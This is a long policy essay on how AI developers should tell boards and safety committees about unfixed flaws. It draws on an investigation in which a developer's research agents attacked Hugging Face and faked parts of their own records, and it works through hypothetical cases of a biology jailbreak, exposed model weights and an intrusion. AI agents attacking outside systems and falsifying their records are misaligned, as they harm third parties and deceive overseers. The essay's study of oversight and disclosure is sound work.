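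| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None, because the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

The investigators' access improved during the investigation, largely because they could say that it was inadequate. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. In their first draft, on August 1, they warned that they could not reach confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second, they warned that most of the agents' activity seemed to be missing. OpenAI repeated their check, found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity, and supplied a much larger set. The final set covered a bit over 90%, and with it the investigators learned that agents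 had faked parts of their own records.

On August 3, METR had offered to go ahead with the smaller set if it could describe the gaps clearly. A company that expects to read "we could not see most of the evidence" in a public report has good reason to provide more of it.

### How a redaction statement works

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report, and METR mentions no requirement that the information be dangerous or that it eventually be made public. OpenAI commented on the drafts in four rounds, three of which included redactions.

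When OpenAI removed something, it and METR tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. METR also put a "redaction summary statement" on the first page, giving its own judgment of whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text does not acknowledge. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it had noted, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

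The same method would suit a report on an unfixed jailbreak. Suppose an evaluator finds that a style of prompt defeats a model's biology safeguards, and the developer removes the description of that style from the report. The evaluator can still conclude that the safeguards fail and note that the report leaves out the method. If the developer also removed the success rate and refused to let the evaluator mention the removal, the evaluator would have to warn readers in its statement that something important was missing. The public could do little with that warning, but a director could ask management for the full version.

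A redaction statement covers only what the investigators saw, so it can't show that a company held back a file. Its usefulness also depends on what they were asked to conclude. For example, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. That context could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether the next model is safe to test, even if it matters little to an account of what the agents did in July.

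METR does not say whether OpenAI could have blocked an unfavorable statement. A future agreement should settle that in advance, because such a statement is most valuable when the company dislikes it.

### What an embargo could justify

Wherever METR gives a reason for one of OpenAI's redactions, the reason is intellectual property (IP). It never cites security.

| Missing information | Stated reason | Could an embargo justify it? |
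|---|---|---|
| Figures such as how much computing each agent could use | IP | No, because there is no flaw to fix |
| How OpenAI trained and used the research model | IP | No |
| How and how often the agents' test machines reset themselves | IP | Only if the details exposed a weakness, and only until OpenAI fixed it |
| All but 30 of the raw excerpts from agents' reasoning | IP | No |
| Search terms that name certain outside services | Nobody had yet publicly linked those services to the incident | Possibly, while the services investigated and made repairs |
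| Names of an account, a code host and a cloud service | None | Possibly, for the same reason |

Little was left to embargo when the report came out on August 26, which helps explain its lack of security redactions. JFrog had already fixed the Artifactory flaws that the agents used, and OpenAI published its own technical account the same day.

A company can have good reasons to keep its training methods from competitors, but they differ from the reasons for a security embargo. A trade secret protects the company rather than its users, and the company may keep it indefinitely. A developer that calls both trade secrets and embargoed flaws "sensitive information" makes its commercial secrecy seem as morally justified as a security precaution.

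Because of the limit on raw excerpts, the public report has only 30 and paraphrases others, while the investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. In at least one case METR left out even a paraphrase, because it was unsure what the agent had meant and did not want to seem more certain than it was.

The IP argument hardly applies to overseers, because directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets and are supposed to oversee its training methods. OpenAI could have given its safety committee the private report, with all the excerpts, on the day it arrived. METR does not mention who at OpenAI received it.

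### Was the investigation independent?

METR and Greenblatt both called the exercise an "excellent precedent". They had a fair case, since OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, gave them transcripts it attested were unredacted, and twice invited them back.

Others were much less impressed. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the details of the attack scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Some critics objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI set the dates, could redact the report, and could decline to invite the same people next time. They contrasted this with the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations and can propose findings, but the agency has legal powers to get evidence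 and writes its own conclusions.

METR partly conceded the point about future access in a footnote. It said that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after serious incidents. It acknowledged that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions.

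That admission matters for the redaction statement, because deciding whether a missing fact is "important" is a judgment call. I don't read it as evidence that METR hid something, and few organizations in its position would have admitted to the pressure. But I give the statement less weight than I would if METR had a legal right to return.

### METR's earlier reviews

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. In August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5, and said this condition applied to none of its other published reports. That October, Anthropic let METR read a less redacted version of a report on sabotage risks and object to any redaction it thought inappropriate.

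In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had first written a private report for each company. METR says the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but "had no editorial control".

The May terms excluded non-public evidence unless the company approved it, whereas the Hugging Face report included it unless OpenAI removed it. Either way, the company could keep a fact secret, but a redaction usually leaves a visible gap, while evidence that a company never approves may leave no trace. However, OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report went beyond redactions, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

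Even when redaction is careful, readers have to trust the evaluator. Brinsa (2026) complained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that with a METR assessment of Anthropic's progress, "the public got the verdict without the evidence". That is a reasonable complaint for the public to make, but a board can avoid the problem by reading the evidence itself.

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. By then, OpenAI had also backed the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress for mandatory independent verification. Better access would fix several of the gaps at OpenAI, but it does not settle what evaluators may pass on. Employees have plenty of access, and some have faced serious consequences for passing on what they knew.

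### Aschenbrenner's memo

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that he had written a memo the year before calling OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". He first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, then sent it to a couple of board members after a major security incident some weeks later. By his account, the board then pressed management about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with directors.

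OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking because he had given three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI. He maintained that he had removed anything sensitive and that staff often asked outsiders for comments this way. He also said OpenAI told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". It thereby denied his explanation of the dismissal but did not address the earlier warning. The two sides may be describing different security incidents, since OpenAI said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion before he joined, while he described an incident after he wrote the memo.

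If his account is right, the memo worked as escalation should. Directors learned of a possible weakness and asked management about it, and the memo stayed out of the press. A company might reasonably worry that directors will hear a one-sided version or receive more memos than they can read, but it can name a director or committee to receive such reports. Punishing an employee for using the only route available mostly teaches others to keep quiet.

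In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They accepted that the process should protect trade secrets.

### The 2026 warnings and dismissals

In September 2026, the *New York Times* described emails from employees about poor monitoring. The employees had taken the more conventional route of writing to executives, which avoids the risk Aschenbrenner took but lets the executives decide whether directors hear about the problem.

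On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

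The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the firings show the dangers of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but the concern doesn't depend on who is right about the facts. Other employees who work with evaluators now have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

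The public facts do not show what information the researchers shared, which policy OpenAI thinks they broke, or whether any of it concerned an unfixed flaw. They also do not show whether OpenAI objected to what METR learned or only to how METR learned it. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee with permission to speak to an evaluator can still send something the permission does not cover.

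OpenAI could explain much about the dismissals without revealing what the researchers shared, by publishing the rule it applied and stating whether METR was already entitled to the material. Sending working attack code through an insecure channel would be a serious lapse. But if the researchers told METR about a problem it needed to understand for its evaluation, the dismissals would look much more like punishment for helping an overseer.

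### Which reports the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers who work for AI developers and whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to stop them from reporting either one. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

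Two older laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies.

| | SB 53 | California's general law | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | A suspected violation of any law or regulation | Suspected fraud or a violation of SEC rules |
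| Report to a director | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Report to a government body | The state attorney general or a federal authority | Any government agency | A federal regulator, law enforcement or Congress |
| Report to a private evaluator such as METR | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

An employee who tells a director is only probably protected, because none of these laws lists directors as recipients. They list people with authority over the employee or authority to investigate the problem. A board has both kinds of authority over the company as a whole, but a company could argue that a single director does not. Another federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, offers stronger remedies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it does not protect an employee who tells only the board.

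SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously. Developers must update those employees every month on the investigation, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must not share it with that person.

A quarter is a long time during an active incident, though. If an employee had used such a channel on May 26, 2026, 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face, directors who received reports every 91 days would have had only about an even chance of hearing about it before the attack.

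Many security concerns also fall short of SB 53's threshold. A memo like Aschenbrenner's, about the theft of research secrets, does not obviously describe a catastrophic danger. It would more likely be protected if it showed that the company was breaking its own published safety framework, which must cover how it secures the weights of unreleased models. Similarly, an employee who knows of a working jailbreak would be safer reporting that the company had made a materially false statement about its safeguards than reporting the jailbreak alone.

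An embargo or nondisclosure agreement cannot override these protections. SEC rules also bar companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, an employee may disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A worried employee can therefore show a lawyer the evidence before deciding whether to report it.

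An employee who reports a qualifying danger to CAISI probably has SB 53's protection, because CAISI is part of the US government. The same report to METR, a private evaluator, is not protected, even if METR is evaluating the same model. An employee who talks to METR must rely on the company's permission, and the October dismissals show why that permission should be in writing.

EU whistleblower rules, which have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, apply to contractors and their staff as well as employees. They may therefore also protect an evaluator who finds such a violation while working for a developer and reports it to the authorities. Protection is less certain for someone in METR's position, who works inside the company for a few days without pay.

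## What to tell a board, and when

Most overseers learn about an unfixed flaw from management, if they learn about it at all. The leading developers have publicly promised to give their boards and trustees regular information about risk in general, but none of the promises described below includes a deadline for telling an overseer about a particular flaw.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic makes the most detailed promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models and how well its protections work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with comments from staff. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies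 heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

A jailbreak that defeated the biology safeguards should appear in a Risk Report, because the report has to discuss how effective the protections are. But each report only has to be complete up to a cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If staff confirmed a jailbreak the day after the cutoff, and the next report came out six months after that one, the board might not read about it for about seven months. Anthropic also promises analyses between reports, but only for new models that pose greater risks, not for new flaws.

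Two routes might be faster. Anthropic promises to brief the trust regularly, which became a formal requirement in April, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It also promises to notify the board promptly if it confirms that staff broke the policy in a way that creates a material safety risk. But an unfixed flaw does not necessarily break the policy, so management could reasonably decide that the second promise doesn't apply. According to Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's special stock entitles it to notice of certain company actions, but discovering a flaw is probably not one of them.

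Directors can also miss a fact they have been given, such as a jailbreak described on page 140 of a long report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to just one of the risks it covers, the danger that models might pursue goals of their own.

Anthropic is unusually willing to risk leaks of its Risk Reports. At least 200 employees receive each report in full. When Anthropic sends a report to outside reviewers, it removes only what it legally must, and it rules out removing information "merely because it is sensitive or to reduce the risk of a leak". With that policy, Anthropic could hardly cite leaks as a reason to hide a flaw's existence from its directors. The policy doesn't settle who should see the exploit, since a Risk Report can describe a failed safeguard without including the exploit that defeats it.

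It also matters which director management tells about an unfixed flaw. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, lists the company's president, Daniela Amodei, as chair of the board and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a member. Under a rule to "tell the chair", management would therefore be telling another executive.

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in early October, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant and that the chief executive could break a tied vote. The trust agreement was not public then, so outsiders could not check whether trustees may demand documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees would need technical help to judge a report about a flaw.

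OpenAI regularly reports to its Safety and Security Committee on model assessments and monitoring after release, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The full board gets periodic briefings. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions.

The committee can halt the release of a model, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that it had delayed some releases. To use this power well, the committee needs to know about serious unfixed flaws before each launch, and a regular report may not arrive in time.

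In September 2026 OpenAI set itself deadlines for telling the public when its models misbehave. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a limit of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. More complex cases take longer. The public is thus promised disclosure of a simple incident within days, while the committee's reports are only "regular". An employee who wants to disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, and the article mentions no further appeal to the committee.

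OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, added a review before staff can use a research model and another before the model is released publicly. A list of unfixed flaws would fit naturally into both reviews, and OpenAI could send it to the committee at the same time.

Google DeepMind relies more on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, these councils were to approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind also said it would aim to inform governments if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The framework gave no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

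### Britain's oversight of Huawei

Governments have more experience telling overseers about secrets that would be dangerous if leaked. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a center in Banbury, England, to look for flaws in the equipment it sold to British networks. The staff had British security clearances, but they worked for Huawei.

The arrangement followed a failure to inform ministers promptly. BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, told officials in 2003 that Huawei might win a big contract. A parliamentary committee found in 2013 that officials had not told ministers until 2006, a year after BT signed the contract. The committee also disliked the idea of Huawei's employees policing their own company.

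The government set up an oversight board for the center in 2014. A senior official from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ chaired it, and the other members came from government, the telecoms companies and Huawei. The center gave technical findings to Huawei, which had to make the repairs, and to the network operators, which had to manage the risk. The board reported each year to the prime minister's national security adviser and published its report.

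These reports were frank without helping attackers. The 2019 edition described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and reported, as evidence, that one product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the encryption library OpenSSL. An engineer can see from this that the product would be hard to keep secure, but an attacker would need to know much more to build a working attack.

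The board was well informed, but it could not make Huawei improve. An overseer in that position can end up publishing the same complaint every year. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had the risks under control, and a year later it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised. In 2019 the center found flaws in broadband equipment so serious that British operators had to take extraordinary steps to protect their networks. In July 2020 the government did order Huawei's removal from 5G networks, but mainly because new American sanctions had cut off the company's supply of chips.

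### Secret flaws in the US government

American intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret to use them for spying. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to report to vendors instead. Under rules published in 2017, an agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those agencies have five business days to respond. If they disagree, representatives of ten departments and agencies discuss the case and vote. At least once a year, they reconsider each flaw they have kept secret.

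Congress learns much less than the agencies do. Under a law passed in December 2019, its intelligence committees receive a classified report each year on how many flaws the agencies reviewed and how many they disclosed to vendors. The public gets fewer totals. The first public figures, released in early 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. It had reviewed ten of those in earlier years and kept them secret, so repeat reviews do lead to some disclosures. The government did not publish how many flaws it still held.

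Some flaws never enter the process. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. The FBI said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the tool but not the technical details. A company could get around a reporting rule in the same way, by hiring a contractor to test its security and report only whether the attacks worked.

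The process also failed in its best-known case, a Windows exploit called EternalBlue. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, criminals used the exploit to spread WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world. A yearly total would not have helped a member of Congress question the decision to keep EternalBlue, because the total would have included it as one flaw among many.

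### Briefing eight members of Congress

US law normally requires the president to tell both congressional intelligence committees about covert operations. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of both parties' leaders in each chamber and each party's senior member on each committee. These briefings rarely concern software flaws, but their rules directly address how to withhold information from an overseer.

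The arrangement worked badly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the government told only a few members of Congress that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of those few, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003. He wrote that he could not fully evaluate the program because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter to prove that he had objected.

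The briefings also left poor records. In 2009 politicians argued about what the CIA had told them years earlier about its harsh interrogation of prisoners. The CIA listed four briefings for Senator Bob Graham. He checked his notebooks, and by his account the agency conceded that three of the four had not happened.

Congress tightened the rules in 2010. A president who limits a briefing to the eight must now give written reasons. The president must also tell the other committee members that the briefing took place and describe its subject in general terms. After 180 days, the president must either give all the members access or provide a new statement of reasons.

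Speed is still a problem. In 2016 the CIA's director, John Brennan, briefed the eight one at a time about Russian interference in the presidential election. He briefed the first on August 11 and the last almost four weeks later, on September 6, two months before the vote.

### The cryptography announcement

In December 2026, the two leading American developers showed how much a company can announce about a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had found, through tests of unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the mathematics, not in a particular program. The companies had told the US government first and worked with officials on what to disclose and when.

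In their statement, the companies advised people to move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect. They plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. But they did not name any algorithm, describe their methods, or disclose exactly when they had made the discoveries.

An ordinary embargo lasts until a fix is ready, but this fix requires much of the world to replace its encryption, which will take years. It was therefore sensible to announce the danger but keep the methods secret. The reason for keeping the discovery dates secret is less clear. They might help a rival judge how capable the unreleased models are, but they would hardly help anyone break encryption. Directors would want the dates because they need them to judge whether management acted quickly. The companies did not mention their boards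 or trustees.

Government announcements three days earlier had been more confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from December 2. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in the other. Both could be true, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. But Reuters could not reconcile the two that day, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Directors who receive only a short summary could be just as confused, so they need someone who can check it against the evidence.

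### Reasons to withhold

Leaks are the most obvious worry. The earlier estimates suggest that a few more directors add little risk unless very few people know the secret, and the surveillance program offers some evidence from a real case. The public learned of it in December 2005, and one of the newspaper's known sources was a Justice Department lawyer, not one of the members of Congress who had been briefed. The risk of leaks is still a good reason to restrict the exploit itself, and the PHP hint showed that a summary needs careful wording.

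Most directors probably could not understand an exploit, which is another objection to telling them about one, but they don't need to. Directors who aren't lawyers often decide whether to settle lawsuits after someone they trust explains the choices. Rockefeller, by contrast, complained that he had nobody to ask.

OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had evaluated models for the US government, to its board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he hoped to provide expertise. He also thinks outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify, and by that standard, one expert on a committee doesn't prove the oversight is good.

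Lawyers may worry most about written briefings. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on its data breach. A court could likewise order an AI developer to hand over a memo that tells directors about an unfixed flaw, and the memo would show when they knew.

But directors can also face legal risk for knowing too little. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's most important risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the lawsuit, managers had received repeated warnings about listeria, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's,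 a lower court held that executives must report serious warning signs to the board.

Such suits are hard to win. Delaware judges dismissed one brought against the directors of the software company SolarWinds after a huge breach, because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. The legal argument therefore supports giving boards short, factual briefings that a lawyer has checked, rather than telling them nothing.

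Another, less familiar risk is that a briefing can make an overseer complicit. Management can later say that the board knew, even if the directors heard only one vague sentence and had no chance to object. This is a good reason to record what the directors are told and give them time to ask questions.

### Reasons to tell

The best argument for telling overseers about unfixed flaws is that they have decisions to make. A committee that can delay a launch cannot use that power sensibly if it doesn't know that a safeguard has failed. In a joint statement in June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence partners told boards and executives that they must be confident their defenses would work in a real incident, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A board has no sound basis for that confidence if management tells it only about the defenses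 that work.

Management also has to judge its own performance. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who decide whether the protections are good enough also want to launch on time. This can cause problems even if they are honest. Someone who has spent three months on a repair may believe it is nearly finished, while a director with no stake in it would ask why it has taken so long.

If a summary might mislead overseers, letting someone outside management compare it with the evidence is better than telling them nothing. There is sometimes an argument for saying nothing, because false reassurance can be worse than ignorance. Yahoo's directors, for example, would have learned little from hearing only that hackers had got into some accounts.

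A rule can treat details of how to exploit a flaw differently from the flaw's existence, severity and status, because the reasons for withholding apply mainly to those details and the reasons for telling the board apply mainly to the rest.

### A proposed rule

No developer has adopted the rule below. It is an inference from the precedents and cases, and its time limits are judgments about what is practical, not research findings.

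1. Separate the status of a flaw from its exploit detail.
2. Start the overseer's clock when staff confirm the flaw, whether or not they have repaired it.
3. Let one technically able delegate from outside management see everything.
4. Log every decision to withhold, with a reason and an end date.
5. Let someone outside management settle disputes.

The rule should cover only serious flaws, or the directors will soon stop reading. A flaw is serious if it defeats a safeguard that the company relies on in its public safety claims, exposes model weights, or gives an intruder or an AI agent administrator-level control. A breach counts whether or not anyone has found the flaw behind it. The number of reports should be manageable. The six incidents that OpenAI first disclosed in September spanned about 11 months, which is roughly one every two months, although it may have had others that it didn't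 disclose.

For each serious flaw, management writes a status note of about a page. The note should give the flaw's severity, the state of the repair, what staff do not yet know, and any earlier warnings about the same system. Listing earlier warnings might have led OpenAI's staff to connect the three about Artifactory before the July 2026 attack.

The deadlines run from confirmation, which means that someone has reproduced the flaw or found good evidence of an intrusion. The developer tells the delegate within 24 hours, the safety committee within seven days, and the full board, the trustees and any evaluator whose work depends on the flaw within 30 days. If any of them has to make a relevant decision sooner, the developer tells them before they make it.

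Management could delay all this by never confirming a flaw. To prevent that, a report that staff have neither confirmed nor ruled out after 72 hours should go to the delegate, marked as unconfirmed. The delegate will see some false alarms, but that is better than letting the company choose when the time limits start.

The delegate should have no executive job and no bonus that depends on a launch. She can read the exploit on the company's systems but not copy it. She then states in writing whether the status note is fair, much as METR did about OpenAI's redactions. Because of Rockefeller's experience, she should also be able to consult one outside expert who accepts the same secrecy terms.

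At OpenAI, Christiano would be an obvious candidate. Anthropic's trustees could choose a director or hire a specialist. A single person might be wrong or grow too close to the security team, so the company should replace that person every two years and let any committee member ask for a second opinion.

The log of withheld information borrows from the 2010 changes to the Gang of Eight rules. Each entry records what management is withholding, from whom and why, with an end date no more than 30 days away. Congress allows 180 days and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process allows a year, but a developer could easily launch a new model before either period ended. Management can renew an entry by giving a new reason. The whole committee sees the log, so its members at least know that something is missing.

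A supplier's embargo or a police request can be a good reason to withhold information, but commercial secrecy and an unfinished repair are not.

If the delegate and management disagree, someone with no stake in the launch should decide within 48 hours. The American process for secret flaws shows the conflict of interest to avoid, because the NSA runs the secretariat and also wants to keep some of the flaws secret. The chair of the safety committee could decide at OpenAI, and the trust could at Anthropic, where it already approves the company's choice of outside reviewers. If nobody decides in time, the information should go to the committee.

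A company could make the deadlines more binding by publishing them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is its official safety framework under California law. If it included these deadlines, a materially false statement about whether OpenAI had met them could break the law. This legal risk also gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises, so some boards may have to insist on specific deadlines.

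### A universal jailbreak for biological help

Suppose a researcher in a company's bounty program reports a prompt that gets past the company's biology safeguards. Staff confirm on a Monday that the prompt works on 41 of 60 test questions about dangerous pathogens. The company plans to launch a more capable model in 20 days.

| By | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The delegate | The success rate, the launch date and the prompt itself |
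| 7 days | The safety committee | The prompt also works on 35 of 60 questions on the new model; staff found no misuse in the last 30 days of records |
| 7 days | The evaluator testing the new model | The same facts and the prompt |
| 30 days | The full board and the trustees | The committee's decision about the launch, the results of the repair and what the company is still withholding |

A biologist with the right clearance can grade the dangerous answers and tell the delegate how useful they would be to an attacker, so the delegate does not need to read them.

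On day 15 the company reports that its repair has cut the success rate of the original prompt to 2 in 60. The evaluator tries variants of it and gets answers to 9 of the 60 questions. A committee that saw only the first figure would probably approve the launch. If it saw both, it might ask for another week of work or launch the model with most of its biology abilities switched off.

The rule could fail at the first step, because someone has to decide that the jailbreak is serious. If staff had tested it on ten easy questions, or recorded each variant as a separate minor problem, the delegate might never have heard about it. She should therefore be able to see the list of all jailbreak reports the company receives, including those it rates as minor. The rule would also achieve little if the committee could delay only new models, since the jailbreak already works on one the public is using.

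### A storage flaw that exposes model weights

An engineer at the same company discovers that about 900 employee and contractor accounts can read the weights of its best model. Only 12 people should have that access. The cause is a flaw in a supplier's storage software, and the supplier wants to keep it secret for 45 days while it prepares a patch. The company removes the extra access on the second day.

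Management might consider the problem over before the committee has to be told about it. The note is still due under the rule, because the notice period began when staff confirmed the flaw.

| By | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The delegate | 900 accounts can read the weights, and how the flaw works, if the supplier's terms allow it |
| 7 days | The safety committee | The weights were exposed for 200 days; access records go back only 45 days and show no copying |
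| 30 days | The full board and the trustees | The same facts, the results of an outside check, and a warning not to trade the supplier's shares |
| 30 days | An evaluator who reviews the company's security | The same facts, and the technical details once the supplier agrees |

An evaluator who tests only for jailbreaks does not need to know about this flaw. The supplier's name can stay in the log until the patch comes out, with an end date of day 30 that can be extended once, to day 45.

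"We found no evidence that anyone copied the weights" would be the most misleading sentence in this case. It is true, but the records cover only 45 of the 200 days, so nobody can check the rest. The delegate's main job is to make sure the committee hears both numbers. The rule cannot recover the missing records, so if someone copied the weights in the first month, the company may never find out, and the committee has to decide whether to act as though it happened.

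If the supplier's terms forbid the company to tell anyone who is not working on a repair, the delegate may have to wait for details of the flaw. The company can still tell her that 900 accounts could read its files, because that is a fact about its own network. In future contracts, it should ask suppliers to accept a named delegate as part of the response team.

### An intrusion in progress

On a Thursday night, the company's security team sees an intruder using a stolen administrator password in its research network. The team wants to watch for a few days to find out how many other accounts the intruder controls. The intruder can probably read the company's email.

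| By | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The delegate and the committee's chair, by phone or in person | An intruder is inside the network, whether the weights are within reach, and who has the authority to cut off access |
| 7 days | The rest of the safety committee, in person | What the intruder has reached, why the team has or has not cut off access, and who outside the company may need a warning |
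| 30 days | The full board, the trustees and affected evaluators | What the intruder took, how the company responded, and what it still does not know |

The case for telling very few people at first is strongest while the security team is watching an active intruder, because a careless email could alert the intruder. Secrecy can also most easily go on too long in this situation, since investigators nearly always want one more day. The decision to keep watching should therefore have its own end date in the log, perhaps 72 hours away, and the delegate should hear the reason for any extension. If the intruder gets close to the weights, the security team should cut off access immediately without waiting for a director's permission.

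The rule is far too slow to stop an attack as fast as the one by OpenAI's agents. Telling the delegate is meant to influence later decisions, such as whether to warn customers or restart the tests.

A deadline for reporting to a regulator may also fall before the seven-day briefing. In that case the company should tell the committee before the regulator, or at least at the same time. If a court order prevents the company from sharing some facts even with its directors, the log should record that a restriction exists, as far as the law allows.

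The rule would fail badly if the intruder had help from inside. An executive who was involved could write a reassuring status note that the security team might not dare to contradict. Staff therefore need the delegate's phone number and written permission to call her directly. They also need a second person to call, in case they suspect the delegate.
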